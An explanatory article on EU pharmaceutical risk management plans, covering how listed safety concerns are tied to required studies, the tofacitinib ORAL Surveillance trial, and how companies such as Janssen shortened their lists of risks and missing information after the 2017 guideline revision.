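The US Food and Drug Administration had already included myocarditis on a working list of events to watch for after COVID-19 vaccination in October 2020. But the listing was not evidence that a particular vaccine causes myocarditis, and the trial was too small to provide much. For example, if the vaccine caused myocarditis in 1 in 20,000 young men and a trial gave it to 3,000 of them, the chance of seeing even one case would be about 14%.

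A longer list of untested groups would probably not have helped. Young men had taken part in the trial, and there was no strong reason to expect the vaccine to be less safe for them, so they were not a missing population even under the 2012 wording. The entry for long-term safety did not cover the problem either, because the inflammation usually appeared within days. Pfizer could add it to the plan as a harm to study and reduce only after doctors' reports and health records revealed it.

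## How each listed gap is tied to a study or a monitoring duty

The company must explain in the pharmacovigilance plan how it will learn more about each safety concern on its list. For an important potential risk, it plans how to confirm or refute the suspicion, and for missing information, how to collect the data. For a harm the medicine is known to cause, the open questions are usually how often it happens and who is most at risk.

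### Routine monitoring and targeted questionnaires

Every company with a medicine on the EU market must collect reports of suspected adverse reactions and look for signals in them, which EMA calls routine pharmacovigilance. Because the law requires this for all medicines, the company describes in the plan only the routine work that goes further for a particular concern.

One example is a follow-up questionnaire. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient on the invented migraine tablet had "hepatitis, now recovered", which is too little to judge whether the tablet was the cause. The company could send the doctor a form asking for the blood test results, the patient's other medicines and alcohol use, and whether anyone had tested for a virus. EMA strongly encourages companies to share their forms with each other on request, so that doctors get similar questions about the same reaction whichever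 medicine the patient took.

The company can also compare the number of reported cases with the number it would expect without the medicine. If severe liver injury normally affects 1 in 50,000 people a year, and 200,000 people take the tablet for a year, about four of them would have it even without the tablet. Twelve reports would be a reason to investigate, but three would give little reassurance, because doctors report only some of the cases they see.

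Whether EMA counts work as routine or additional depends partly on what doctors already do. The work is still routine if regulators ask the company to record tests that a patient with the reaction would normally have, but it is additional if the doctor has to send a blood sample to a special laboratory.

According to EMA's format guidance, routine monitoring may be enough for a concern that is already well understood. It is a weak way to settle an open question, because reports come without a comparison group and a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack may not suspect an arthritis tablet. EMA therefore expects most important potential risks to need further evaluation.

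### Registries, cohort studies and trials

Additional activities include laboratory and animal work, clinical trials, and studies that observe patients without changing their treatment. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take the medicine and usually compare them with similar people who don't. A registry enrols people who have a particular disease or take a particular medicine, and records what happens to them over time. The company can also extend a trial it has already run and keep following the volunteers.

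Some studies examine how doctors prescribe a medicine rather than the harms it causes. In one of EMA's examples, a company uses prescribing data to find out whether doctors lower the dose for patients with kidney disease, as the product information advises, and whether they prescribe the medicine off-label to children.

The company brings all its additional studies together in a summary table, where each row names the safety concerns that the study addresses. Suppose that the list for the migraine tablet has severe liver injury as a potential risk, and long-term use and use in pregnancy as missing information. The table might look like this (the studies and dates are invented):

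| Study and status | Objective | Safety concerns addressed | Milestones | Due dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort study in health records, planned | Compare severe liver injury in 30,000 users and in people on other preventive medicines | Severe liver injury | Protocol; final report | 30/06/2027; 31/12/2031 |
| Trial extension, ongoing | Follow 1,000 trial volunteers for three years | Long-term use; severe liver injury | Final report | 31/03/2030 |
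| Pregnancy registry, planned | Record the outcomes of 300 pregnancies | Use in pregnancy | Yearly updates; final report | Every January; 31/12/2034 |

An entry can need several studies, and any of them may also serve other entries. EMA requires a due date for every final report, but expects earlier milestones, such as an interim analysis, only if a regulator has asked for them. The dates are worth checking, because one of EMA's own sample rows has the final report due a month before the protocol.

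A study's size determines which questions it can answer. If the tablet severely injured the liver of 1 in 5,000 users a year, the cohort study should find about six cases among 30,000 people followed for a year each. The chance of finding none would be e^(−6), or about 0.25%. Finding none would therefore rule out that rate and, by the rule of three, any rate above about 1 in 10,000.

A cohort study can still give a misleading result. Doctors who have heard about the liver concern may avoid giving the tablet to heavy drinkers. The tablet's users would then have healthier livers than the comparison group, and the tablet would look safer than it is. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment, but the company would have to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers instead of using existing records.

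Assessors check whether each proposed study is necessary, feasible and able to answer the scientific question. They also check that it isn't promotional, because a company could otherwise pay doctors to enrol patients in a "safety study" whose real purpose is to get the doctors to prescribe the medicine.

### How binding each study is

Regulators place each required study in one of three categories. The main legal references are the EU's two basic laws on medicines, Regulation 726/2004 (for central approvals) and Directive 2001/83/EC.

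| Category | When regulators use it | Main legal basis | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The study is key to the balance of benefit and risk, so it is a condition of the authorisation | Regulation, Articles 9(4)(cb) and 10a(1)(a); Directive, Articles 21a(b) and 22a(1)(a) | Mandatory, with penalties |
| 2 | The study is a specific obligation of a conditional authorisation or of one under exceptional circumstances | Regulation, Articles 14-a and 14(8); Directive, Article 22 | Mandatory, with penalties |
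| 3 | An authority requires the study to investigate a safety concern or to check that a measure to reduce risk works | Directive, Article 104(3)(c), the duty to operate a risk management system | Legally enforceable |

Regulators can impose a category 1 study when they approve the medicine, or later if new concerns arise. If they impose one later, the company can ask to respond in writing before the obligation becomes final.

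Category 2 depends on the type of authorisation. A conditional authorisation lets a company sell a medicine for an unmet medical need before the evidence is complete, if it supplies the rest afterwards. It lasts one year at a time. An authorisation under exceptional circumstances applies when the company cannot be expected to produce complete evidence, such as when the disease is too rare. EMA reassesses these medicines every year.

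Category 3 covers the other studies that a regulator wants but has not made conditions of the authorisation. EMA describes these studies as legally enforceable but mentions penalties only for the other two categories. If a company neglected a category 3 study of a serious concern, regulators could make the study a condition.

The category also determines who approves the study's design. For an observational study in category 1 or 2, the company must send a draft protocol to PRAC before the study starts (or to the national regulator, if the study takes place only in the country that ordered it). Under Article 107n of the Directive, PRAC has 60 days to respond. It can object if the study would promote the medicine or if the design would not answer the question. The company also needs approval for major changes to the protocol, and it must submit the final report within 12 months of the end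 of data collection.

An observational study in category 3 is exempt from this mandatory review, although regulators can still ask to see the protocol. It must follow the general rules in Article 107m, which ban promotional studies and limit payments to doctors to compensation for their time and expenses. Clinical trials in any category come under separate clinical trial law.

The article numbers cited here will go out of date. According to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report, the EU published its new pharmaceutical legislation on 3 December 2026, and the new rules apply from December 2028. EMA will go from five committees on human medicines to two, one of which will be PRAC.

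### When no study is feasible

Some risks are too rare to study, and some studies would take too long. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, so the company would expect about nine cases among 300 pregnancies in the migraine tablet's registry. If the tablet doubled the risk, the company would expect 18 cases and have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. But for a single defect that affects 1 in 1,000 babies, the registry would most likely record no cases even if the tablet doubled the risk. And if doctors enrol only 20 pregnancies a year, the company will need 15 years to reach 300.

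EMA expects the studies in a plan to be feasible, so a company that lists a gap does not have to attempt an infeasible study. It must still cover the entry with some activity, usually routine monitoring, perhaps with a questionnaire and a regular review of all the cases so far. This may produce little evidence, and an entry can stay on the list for years with no other activity to address it.

Companies can sometimes make a study feasible by running it together. EMA encourages joint studies, particularly registries. It strongly encourages makers of generics to contribute to the original company's studies when it is important to have all the data in one place, for example in a pregnancy registry. A registry covering every medicine in a class can reach a useful size much sooner than a registry for a single product.

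Regulators can also narrow the approved use if a serious doubt will probably never be resolved. This protects the excluded patients from an unknown risk, but it may deny them a medicine that would have helped. If there is no realistic way to learn more about an item listed as missing information, that can be an argument for removing it from the list.

### Who checks the plan

PRAC appoints one of its members to lead the assessment of each centrally approved medicine's plan, working with colleagues from the committee that gives the opinion on approval. If they think an entry is missing or routine monitoring isn't enough, they can require changes before or after the plan is approved. A company that adds an entry at a regulator's request can cite that request as its reason.

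When a national regulator demands a plan for an older medicine that has none, it can limit the plan to the concern that prompted the request or ask for a full review of the medicine's safety.

A company must update the plan when the list of safety concerns changes or when it adds, drops or significantly alters an additional study. A new study population counts as a significant change, as does a new due date for the final results. Each update normally comes with a marked-up copy, so an assessor can see that a deadline has moved. EMA says that regulators can also, in exceptional cases, set the date of the next update as a condition of the authorisation.

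Under Regulation 658/2007, the European Commission can fine the holder of a central authorisation up to 5% of its EU turnover in the previous business year for ignoring a mandatory study. If the breach continues, the Commission can add daily payments of up to 2.5% of average daily turnover. Regulators can also change, suspend or revoke an authorisation when a company does not meet its conditions.

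Regulators can't easily make a convincing threat to revoke an authorisation, because the patients who take the medicine would lose it. This is hardest for medicines that meet an unmet need, which are the ones that can get conditional authorisations. In the first ten years of the conditional route, the EU granted 30 such authorisations and suspended or revoked none of them, according to EMA's review of the period.

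Regulators have acted more readily on bad results than on missing ones. In November 2016 the EU conditionally approved Lartruvo, a medicine for soft tissue sarcoma, based largely on a trial in 133 patients. The EU also required a larger trial, which found that Lartruvo did not prolong patients' lives, and in April 2019 EMA recommended revoking the authorisation. The larger trial concerned efficacy, but it shows that a specific obligation can lead regulators to reverse their position on a medicine when the company completes the required study.

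### What the public can see

Anyone can read the summary table for a centrally approved medicine if EMA has published its risk management plan since October 2023. The table is in the main body of the plan, along with a description of each study and a summary that lists studies that are conditions of the authorisation separately from those that are not. Any conditions also appear in the published authorisation documents.

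EMA publishes two annexes with the main body of the plan, containing the follow-up questionnaires and the details of any extra measures to reduce risk. The study protocols and the record of changes to the plan are in annexes that EMA does not publish with the main body, so a reader may have to compare successive versions of the plan to find out whether a deadline has slipped. The best place to look for the protocol of a required observational study is EMA's public register.

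For medicines with national approvals, each country's regulator decides how to publish the information. The law guarantees only a public summary of the plan.

### Tofacitinib: two potential risks and one trial

Tofacitinib, which Pfizer sells as Xeljanz, is a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis and several other inflammatory diseases. It blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that immune cells use to pass on signals. The United States approved it in November 2012. EMA recommended against approval in 2013, partly because of unresolved concerns about serious infections and cancers, and the EU approved it only in March 2017.

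Pfizer's EU plan for tofacitinib at the time of approval listed cardiovascular harm and cancer as important potential risks, except for non-melanoma skin cancer. That group of cancers, which is common and usually curable, was already an identified risk. Both potential risks were plausible because tofacitinib raises cholesterol and suppresses parts of the immune system that help to destroy tumours. But rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart disease and of some cancers, so reports from doctors could not show whether the drug raised these risks further.

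The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required Pfizer to run a large safety trial called ORAL Surveillance, which began recruiting in 2014. Pfizer's EU plan drew on this trial and on registries in several European countries. Ytterberg, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Cardiovascular and Cancer Risk with Tofacitinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis*.

The trial enrolled patients aged 50 or over who had at least one cardiovascular risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, and whose arthritis was still active despite standard treatment. These patients were at higher risk of heart attacks and cancers, which made a difference between treatments easier to detect. The investigators randomly assigned 1,455 patients to the usual dose of tofacitinib, 1,456 to twice that dose and 1,451 to a TNF inhibitor, an older type of arthritis drug. Half the patients were followed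 for at least four years.

| Outcome | Tofacitinib, both doses (2,911 patients) | TNF inhibitor (1,451 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 98 (3.4%) | 37 (2.5%) | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) |
| Cancer, except non-melanoma skin cancer | 122 (4.2%) | 42 (2.9%) | 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) |

A hazard ratio of 1.33 means that patients on tofacitinib had cardiovascular events at about a 33% higher rate than patients on the older drugs. The investigators had decided in advance to call tofacitinib "non-inferior" (acceptably close in safety) only if the top of the confidence interval was below 1.8. Tofacitinib failed that test for both cardiovascular events and cancer. For cancer, the whole interval was above 1, so chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference. For cardiovascular events, the interval included both 1 and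 values near 2, so the trial could not rule out either no increase in risk or a near doubling.

The intervals are wide because their width depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients, and more than 4,000 patients followed for years had only 135 cardiovascular events. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. Here that is √(1/98 + 1/37), or about 0.19. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.46. Dividing and multiplying the hazard ratio of 1.33 by this factor gives an interval of 0.91 to 1.94. A smaller or shorter study would have recorded fewer events and produced a wider interval.

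The trial also exposed a problem outside its two main questions. By early 2019, the monitors had found more blood clots in the lungs and more deaths among patients on the higher dose than among those on TNF inhibitors. Pfizer moved the higher-dose patients to the lower dose, and later that year EMA restricted the use of tofacitinib in people at high risk of clots.

Pfizer announced the main results in January 2021. In June, PRAC recommended that people over 65, current and past smokers, and anyone with other risk factors for heart disease or cancer receive tofacitinib only if they had no suitable alternative. EMA then reviewed the other JAK inhibitors for inflammatory diseases and concluded in late 2022 that similar restrictions should apply to them. The European Commission made the measures binding in March 2023.

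An observational study alone might well have left the cardiovascular question open. *Tofacitinib and risk of cardiovascular outcomes* (Khosrow-Khavar et al., 2022) compared tofacitinib with TNF inhibitors in the insurance records of about 100,000 American patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.01. Among patients chosen to resemble those in the trial, the ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.69. These results are compatible with the trial's if the extra risk falls mainly on older patients with other risk factors, but the records alone would have given regulators much less reason to act.

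The trial had no placebo group, so part of the difference could come from TNF inhibitors lowering the risk. This hardly matters to a doctor choosing between the two treatments, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether tofacitinib causes heart attacks.

The listing and the required trial worked, but slowly. The trial gave an answer more than eight years after the drug's American approval and nearly four years after its European one. In the meantime, doctors prescribed the drug to many people who should now normally receive a different treatment.

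### Late studies, and how companies keep track

ORAL Surveillance took years because heart attacks and cancers accumulate slowly. Other required studies are late because nobody has started them. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that companies agreed or were ordered to do in 2009 and 2010 for medicines in the United States. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half, about a quarter were delayed or still running, and about a fifth had not begun.

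These figures are old, and American rules differ from European ones. The figures also mix safety studies with studies of other questions, so they don't show how often studies of EU safety concerns are delayed. But the pressures are similar in Europe. Once a medicine is on sale, the company earns money from it whether or not the study progresses, and patients have less reason to join a trial when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

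A count of overdue studies would also depend on which deadline it used. If a company asks for two more years and the regulator agrees, a study that misses its original deadline can still count as on time. A fair measure would compare the date of the final report with the original due date.

Some delays probably start with poor record-keeping. A company may have dozens of medicines, each with a plan that local offices adapt for their own countries. Ingate, Bendall and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking a Medicine’s Regulatory Risk Management Commitments Provides Better Transparency and Oversight*, describe companies that track their commitments with anything from spreadsheets and e-mail to specialised software. Spreadsheets can be enough for a small company with few products, but in a larger one, local offices may keep separate lists that headquarters cannot see, and the information goes out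 of date. If a contractor does the work, the company may not have ready access to progress data.

Ingate and colleagues describe a remedy: a shared database that reminds staff of approaching due dates, flags missed ones, and gives an overview to senior staff, such as the person legally responsible for the company's safety monitoring. They work for a consultancy, a software firm and the drug company Takeda, so some of them have a commercial interest in recommending such systems. Much of their account concerns educational materials for doctors and patients, which have to reach every country in the right version, but the database can also hold study milestones. Such software can stop a company from forgetting a deadline, but it does little about a study that cannot find enough patients or one that the company is in no hurry to finish.

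## How entries are reclassified or taken off the list

Once a study's results are available, the company has to decide what they mean for the entry that prompted the study. It may propose reclassifying the entry or removing it from the list, and regulators assess the proposal with the updated plan. A company can also propose removing an entry because it no longer expects any study to answer the question. According to Esslinger and colleagues, Revision 2 of Module V was the first version to set out grounds for these changes.

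### The permitted moves

| Entry | What has changed | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Important potential risk | Evidence confirms that the medicine causes the harm | It becomes an important identified risk |
| Important potential risk | Evidence does not support a causal link | It comes off the list |
| Important potential risk | No feasible activity is expected to teach more | It may come off the list |
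| Missing information | There are now enough safety data on the group or use | It comes off the list |
| Missing information | The data point to a particular harm | It becomes a potential or identified risk |
| Missing information | No feasible activity is expected to teach more | It may come off the list |
| Important identified risk | The harm is well understood and doctors manage it as part of ordinary care | It may come off the list |

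An entry is resolved when evidence answers its question, whatever the answer is. It is removed when it leaves the list for any reason. A potential risk that becomes an identified risk is resolved but stays on the list. If a company drops an entry because nobody can learn more about it, the entry is removed but unresolved.

The rules allow entries to be removed even when there is no new evidence. Von Bruchhausen and Schirp (2020), in *Risk management plans in the EU*, note that a lack of data over time can be a reason to remove a potential risk or an item of missing information, even though a lack of data can also be why a gap was listed in the first place.

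A harm can be taken off the list even if the medicine can still cause it. Anaphylaxis, a known risk of Comirnaty, was no longer on the vaccine's list by November 2022.

Suppose the planned cohort study of the invented migraine tablet follows 30,000 people for a year each and finds eight cases of severe liver injury, when the usual rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce fewer than one. The company would then reclassify severe liver injury as an identified risk. If the study found no cases, it would rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000. The company could then drop the entry if regulators agreed that a rarer injury would not change who should take the tablet.

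But the tablet might sell badly, so that only 2,000 people ever take it for a year. If it injured the liver of 1 in 5,000 users, the chance of seeing at least one case among them would be about 33%. The company could argue that no feasible study will settle the matter and ask to remove the entry, even though it would have almost the same evidence about the liver as it did at approval.

### Janssen's questions about a potential risk

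Soon after Revision 2 took effect, Janssen set up a working group of safety, medical, regulatory and clinical staff to apply it. The group wrote one decision chart for each class of safety concern and sent staff to an EMA information day in December 2017 to learn what the agency expected.

The company first tried the charts on two medicines of the same class, both on the market for more than ten years. The two product teams made similar decisions, which Esslinger and colleagues take as support for the method. The agreement shows that different teams can apply the charts consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions were right, since both teams worked for the same company and followed the same questions.

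Under the final chart, which Janssen approved in February 2019, a team reviewing a potential risk works through these questions:

1. If the medicine does cause the harm, would that be likely to change the balance of benefit and risk? If not, the harm does not belong on the list.
2. Is the company doing or planning any work on the question, beyond collecting reports and looking for signals? If not, it should start some.
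3. When that work reaches a milestone, what does the evidence show? If it confirms the link, the harm becomes an identified risk. If it refutes the link, or shows that the harm would matter less than expected, the entry comes off.
4. Could any activity teach more? If not, the team may remove the entry, provided that the plan does not need any measures to reduce the risk.
5. If the plan does contain such measures, have doctors adopted them as standard practice, or do the measures need changing?

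Under the second question, the absence of a study is a reason to start one, which helps keep the entry from being neglected. Under the fourth, if the team concludes that no study would help, the same absence becomes part of the case for removing the entry. The outcome then depends on what the team considers feasible, and Esslinger and colleagues do not specify how large, slow or expensive a study must be before a team can rule it out.

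### Janssen's questions about missing information

The chart for missing information starts with Module V's three conditions for listing a gap. An entry that fails any of them comes off the list, and many entries written before 2017 were bound to fail at least one.

If the entry passes, the team checks whether the company is working on it or plans to, and starts the work if not. At each milestone, the team reviews the findings. It reclassifies the entry as a potential or identified risk if there is evidence of an important harm, and removes it if there is evidence that the drug is about as safe in these patients as in others.

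The last step applies after the medicine has been on the market for "a reasonable amount of time". If the team then decides that no present or future activity could add to what is known, it should remove the missing information entry. The instruction for potential risks is weaker. A team *may* remove one on this ground, but only if the plan needs no measures to reduce the risk. The difference makes some sense, since it is hard to design a measure against a harm that nobody has named. But it also makes missing information the easiest kind of entry to remove while the question behind it is still open.

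Nobody has defined a reasonable amount of time. The 2016 draft used a similar phrase, allowing companies to remove some identified risks from the plans of products marketed for "a long time". In the consultation comments that EMA published, the trade association AESGP complained about this phrase and asked whether it meant a regulatory deadline or a judgement based on evidence. It also asked how a company should remove a risk that a regulator had told it to list.

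The draft suggested reviewing the whole list twice, first when the authorisation is renewed after five years and again when regulators start to assess generic versions, usually eight or nine years after approval. Because makers of generics copy the original medicine's safety concerns, an entry removed by then would probably never appear in their plans.

### How far Janssen's lists shrank

Between March 2018 and March 2020, Janssen re-evaluated the plans for 22 products and submitted them to EU regulators. It did this twice for four of the products, as new data arrived. Esslinger and colleagues counted the entries before the re-evaluation and after regulators had approved the changes. The median number of entries per product fell from 18.5 to 3.5. The middle half of products had between 15 and 24 entries before and between 1 and 9 after.

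| Class of entry | Median reduction per product | Middle half of products |
|---|---|---|
| All safety concerns | 82.4% | 55.0% to 93.8% |
| Important identified risks | 84.9% | 25.0% to 100% |
| Important potential risks | 86.9% | 42.9% to 100% |
| Missing information | 75.0% | 60.0% to 100% |

At least about a quarter of the products therefore had no missing information left. The percentages for single classes can overstate how many entries were removed, because an item reclassified from missing information to potential risk counts as a reduction in missing information even though it is still on the list. Regulators also asked Janssen to merge entries with a similar cause, such as different types of infection, and merging entries shortens the list without dropping the subject.

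EMA stopped accepting updates under the old version of Module V at the end of March 2018, so Janssen was applying the narrower definitions to lists it had drawn up under broader ones. A company can make that switch only once, so the same review repeated five years later would presumably remove far fewer entries.

The new rules appear to have done more to shorten the lists than new findings did. Janssen divided its products into those on the market for less than five years, for five to 15 years, and for more than 15 years, and the median reduction was between 75% and 94% in every group. If new evidence had been the main reason, medicines with a long history of use should have lost a much larger share of their entries than recent ones. The comparison is rough because the youngest group had only five products.

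### The reasons Janssen gave

Esslinger and colleagues give examples for each reason but do not count how many entries left the list for each one. Their examples can still be sorted by whether anyone had answered the question:

| Reason for removal | Janssen's examples | Had evidence answered the question? |
|---|---|---|
| The data did not support a causal link | Congestive heart failure; anaemia | Yes |
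| Enough data had accumulated | Long-term safety | Yes |
| The harm was well understood and doctors could manage it | High blood sugar; urinary tract infection | Largely |
| No activity was likely to teach more | Guillain-Barré syndrome; use in the elderly | No |
| The use was outside the approval | Children; breastfeeding women | No |
| Another entry already covered it | Opportunistic infections, under "serious infections" | The question stayed on the list |

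Guillain-Barré syndrome is a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Janssen removed it from one list because it is so rare that further work was unlikely to reveal more. A rough calculation supports the claim. Suppose the syndrome normally affects 1.5 in 100,000 people a year and a medicine doubles the rate. Researchers would need about 1.5 million patient-years on the medicine, and as many in a comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and few medicines have enough users for that.

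Esslinger and colleagues group identified and potential risks together in this part of their results, so it is unclear which kind the syndrome was. If it was an identified risk, Janssen already knew that the medicine could cause it and stopped only trying to learn details such as exactly how often it does. If it was a potential risk, the company stopped trying to find out whether its medicine causes the syndrome, which can paralyse people.

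Janssen removed "use in the elderly" from the list where the disease mostly affects the young and so too few older people had taken the medicine. Researchers would have struggled to find patients for a study. But older people with the disease may still receive the medicine, and their doctors know no more about its safety than they did before the entry was removed.

A company can remove an entry about a use outside the approval even if the question is still unanswered. Janssen did this with "use in nursing mothers" for medicines that breastfeeding women must not take. The product information already included advice to doctors to avoid such use, and the protection depends on doctors following it.

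All eight authors worked for Janssen or its affiliates, and they wrote the paper partly to recommend the charts to other companies. They report that regulators agreed with the proposals with few exceptions, but do not say how many the regulators refused. The agreement is some evidence that the proposals were sound, because an assessor who doubts a proposal can insist that the entry stay. It is weaker evidence about individual entries, because the regulators were applying the same new guideline and also wanted shorter lists.

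In 2020, von Bruchhausen and Schirp described EMA's feedback on removals as inconsistent. They wrote that the agency sometimes accepted removals without hesitation and at other times told companies to keep entries that had no additional study or risk-reduction measure.

### Seven medicines at Boehringer Ingelheim

A review of plans at Boehringer Ingelheim, von Bruchhausen and Schirp's employer, spans a longer period. It covers 64 versions of the plans for seven of the company's medicines, dated from January 2006 to October 2020. Of the 197 safety concerns in those plans, the company removed 129 (about 65%) and reclassified 19 (about 10%).

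These percentages cannot be compared directly with Janssen's. The Boehringer Ingelheim review followed every entry in almost 15 years of plans, including recent ones that had little time to change. Janssen compared lists shortly before and after a single exercise. At both companies, most entries did not last, even though the Boehringer Ingelheim plans date back to well before the 2017 revision.

Almost seven entries were removed for each of the 19 that were reclassified. A removal can also mean that a question was resolved, because a company removes a potential risk when good evidence clears the medicine. Some reclassifications don't follow from new evidence, such as Janssen's move of exposure during pregnancy to missing information. We therefore can't tell how many questions were answered by counting removals and reclassifications.

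### What happens after a removal

Removing an entry from the list ends the plan's specific commitment to investigate it. The company continues its routine monitoring of the medicine, and the entry can return to the list if something new emerges.

A risk removed from the plan may remain in the periodic safety update report. The narrower definitions of 2017 apply only to the plan, so a company cannot drop a risk from the report merely because it has left the plan. Von Bruchhausen and Schirp say that EMA might ask the company to keep it in the report, either as an important risk or as a topic to monitor. In some cases, routine monitoring without any mention in the report could be enough. As of 2020 there was no clear guidance on which option to choose, because EMA had paused its planned update of the rules for these reports.

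The plan is an EU document, but regulators elsewhere use the same periodic report and may have their own lists of concerns. For a medicine sold around the world, the same harm could be an identified risk in one country, a potential risk in another and absent from the EU plan. The company has to explain these differences in the report.

Doctors are more likely to read the product information than either document. A known harm normally appears there whether or not the plan lists it, but a suspected harm or a gap in knowledge may not. In Japan, where regulators can end a plan altogether, *Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan* found that 16 of 69 medicines whose plans had ended had important potential risks that the package insert did not mention.

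For a centrally approved medicine, the part of the updated plan that EMA now publishes has a section on new and reclassified safety concerns. A reader can look there for a change but has to find the right version, and someone who opens only the latest one may see a short list and not know that it was once much longer.

### Cleared lists or lost questions

Companies say they shortened the lists to tidy them up, and there is good evidence that the old lists needed it. Von Bruchhausen and Schirp recall that many lists grew with each assessment of the periodic report, until some products had more than 20 entries. For many of the risks, the only action was a warning in the product information. *Regulatory Matters*, an article in the same medical writers' journal, says that the long lists and the work they required had become a significant burden. Removing an entry with no attached study does not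 cancel any research.

The case for removing an entry is most convincing for identified risks. If doctors already know that a medicine raises blood sugar and routinely check for it, keeping that harm on a list of matters to investigate achieves little. The case is also convincing when good data have refuted a suspected risk.

The case for removing entries is less convincing for missing information. Esslinger and colleagues say that these entries were commonly removed because the definition had changed and they no longer met it, even though the patients concerned were the same. Many of these entries probably never needed to be listed, such as the safety of a medicine in people with kidney disease when the kidneys barely clear it. But a company could also use the new definition to remove a gap simply because nobody had looked for a reason to worry about it.

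An entry with no study attached can also be useful, because it gives an assessor a reason to ask why the company is not studying the question. Janssen's own charts present the lack of a study as something to correct. Once the entry is removed, the company no longer has to explain the gap in each new version of the plan.

To find out which description fits better, a reviewer would need to count the removed entries by reason and check how many had a study under way or planned. Janssen's published results include neither count. The products' ages and the authors' comments on missing information suggest that a large share of the entries were removed because the rules changed, not because the questions had been answered. The problem is less with the removals themselves than with how people might use the figures, for example by treating the 82% reduction in the list as an equal reduction in uncertainty.

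The hardest cases are questions that a company had good reason to ask but no practical way to answer, such as whether a medicine causes a very rare nerve disorder, or how safe it is for older patients when the disease mainly affects young people. Keeping these questions among the active entries would commit the company to work that is unlikely to succeed, but deleting them would make the medicine look better understood than it is. A plan could instead keep them under a separate heading for open questions that nobody expects to answer, with the date and the reason the company stopped trying. This would take the company little work, and an assessor could reopen a question if the medicine became more widely used or a new source of health records made a study possible.

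## How many listed gaps are answered after approval

Five years after the EU approved a group of 48 drugs, companies and regulators had resolved 20.7% of the uncertainties (potential risks and missing information) listed at approval, according to *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014), a cohort study by Niels Vermeer of Utrecht University and his colleagues. New uncertainties joined the lists at a similar rate, so the total hardly changed.

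### The 48 drugs and how the researchers counted

The EU approved these drugs between 2006 and 2009, according to Vermeer's doctoral thesis, *Pharmacovigilance of biologicals* (2015). World Pharmaceuticals, a trade magazine that interviewed him, reports that the first plans contained more than 600 safety concerns, a median of 13 per drug, and that 74% were uncertainties. That works out at nine or ten uncertainties per drug. After five years, companies had typically resolved about two and added about two new ones.

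The researchers chose two kinds of drug likely to have many open questions. Some were biologicals, which manufacturers make in or extract from living sources. The others were small-molecule drugs (conventional chemical medicines) for long-term use, which few trial volunteers had taken for as long as patients would. The result may not hold for a drug that people take for a week. But gaps were resolved at the same rate in both groups, so the low figure is not limited to biologicals.

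To measure progress, the researchers checked what happened to each plan's original entries in later versions. This measured changes to the plans, which can differ from changes in knowledge. Vermeer told the magazine that a company might learn something new and add it to the product information while the entry stayed in the plan. Comirnaty's entry for pregnancy, for example, stayed on the list after much of the evidence was available. The count can also overstate progress if a company drops an entry without new evidence and the researchers treat the question as resolved.

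Vermeer, who was also an assessor at the Dutch medicines regulator and so knew the plans from practice, had expected a higher share. If companies kept resolving the original uncertainties at the same pace, half would still be open after about 15 years. (At a constant rate r, the share still open after t years is e^(−rt). Setting e^(−5r) to 0.793 gives a rate of about 4.6% a year.) The real pace could be slower if companies answer the easy questions first, or faster if many long studies report just after the fifth year.

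### Why entries left the lists of 17 biologicals

A smaller study, *Development of safety concerns within RMPs after approval* (Vermeer, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2013), gives the reasons for the changes. It followed 17 biologicals that the EU approved between November 2005 and December 2009. The median follow-up was 59 months, during which the company typically updated the plan eight times.

The first plans contained 251 safety concerns. By the end of 2012, companies had changed 43 of them, reclassifying 23 and dropping 20. The researchers described a dropped entry as one where the issue was "resolved or sufficiently studied", but the reasons they recorded do not always fit that description:

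| Reason for dropping the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| The company completed a study it had committed to | 9 |
| Other studies supplied the evidence | 3 |
| No new data | 4 |
| Unknown | 4 |

So at least four of the 20 entries left the lists even though nobody had learned anything new. Studies led to 12 of the removals, and companies had promised most of those studies. This is some evidence that attaching a study to an entry helps answer it, although 12 answers in about five years is a small number for 17 plans.

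Companies reclassified or dropped 29 of 99 potential risks, but only 11 of 103 items of missing information. One likely reason for the difference is that a missing-information entry such as "use in children" doesn't specify a harm to look for, and researchers may have to recruit patients whom doctors seldom treat with the drug.

In total, companies changed 40 of the 202 uncertainties (19.8%), very close to the result for the 48 drugs. This agreement is weak confirmation because the same research group studied drugs from the same years, and the two cohorts probably overlap.

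Companies also added 59 new concerns to the 17 plans, more than the number of existing concerns they changed. Studies prompted 20 of the additions, reports from doctors and patients prompted ten, and new approved uses prompted nine. The other 20 had other or mixed origins. A growing list can therefore be a sign that monitoring works, since many of the additions were unknown at approval.

### Medicines approved since 2017

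Both cohorts consist of drugs approved long before Revision 2 of Module V narrowed the lists. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for medicines that the EU approved under the 2017 rules.

The nearest later study, *Impact of Changing Regulations and the Dynamic Nature of European Risk Management* (Holm, Ruppert and Ramsden, 2022), reviews seven medicines, mostly older ones, from a single company, Boehringer Ingelheim. The company removed 129 entries, only 21 of them because of dedicated post-authorisation studies. The number of entries also fell after new guidelines in 2012 and 2017, so part of the turnover reflects changes in the rules.

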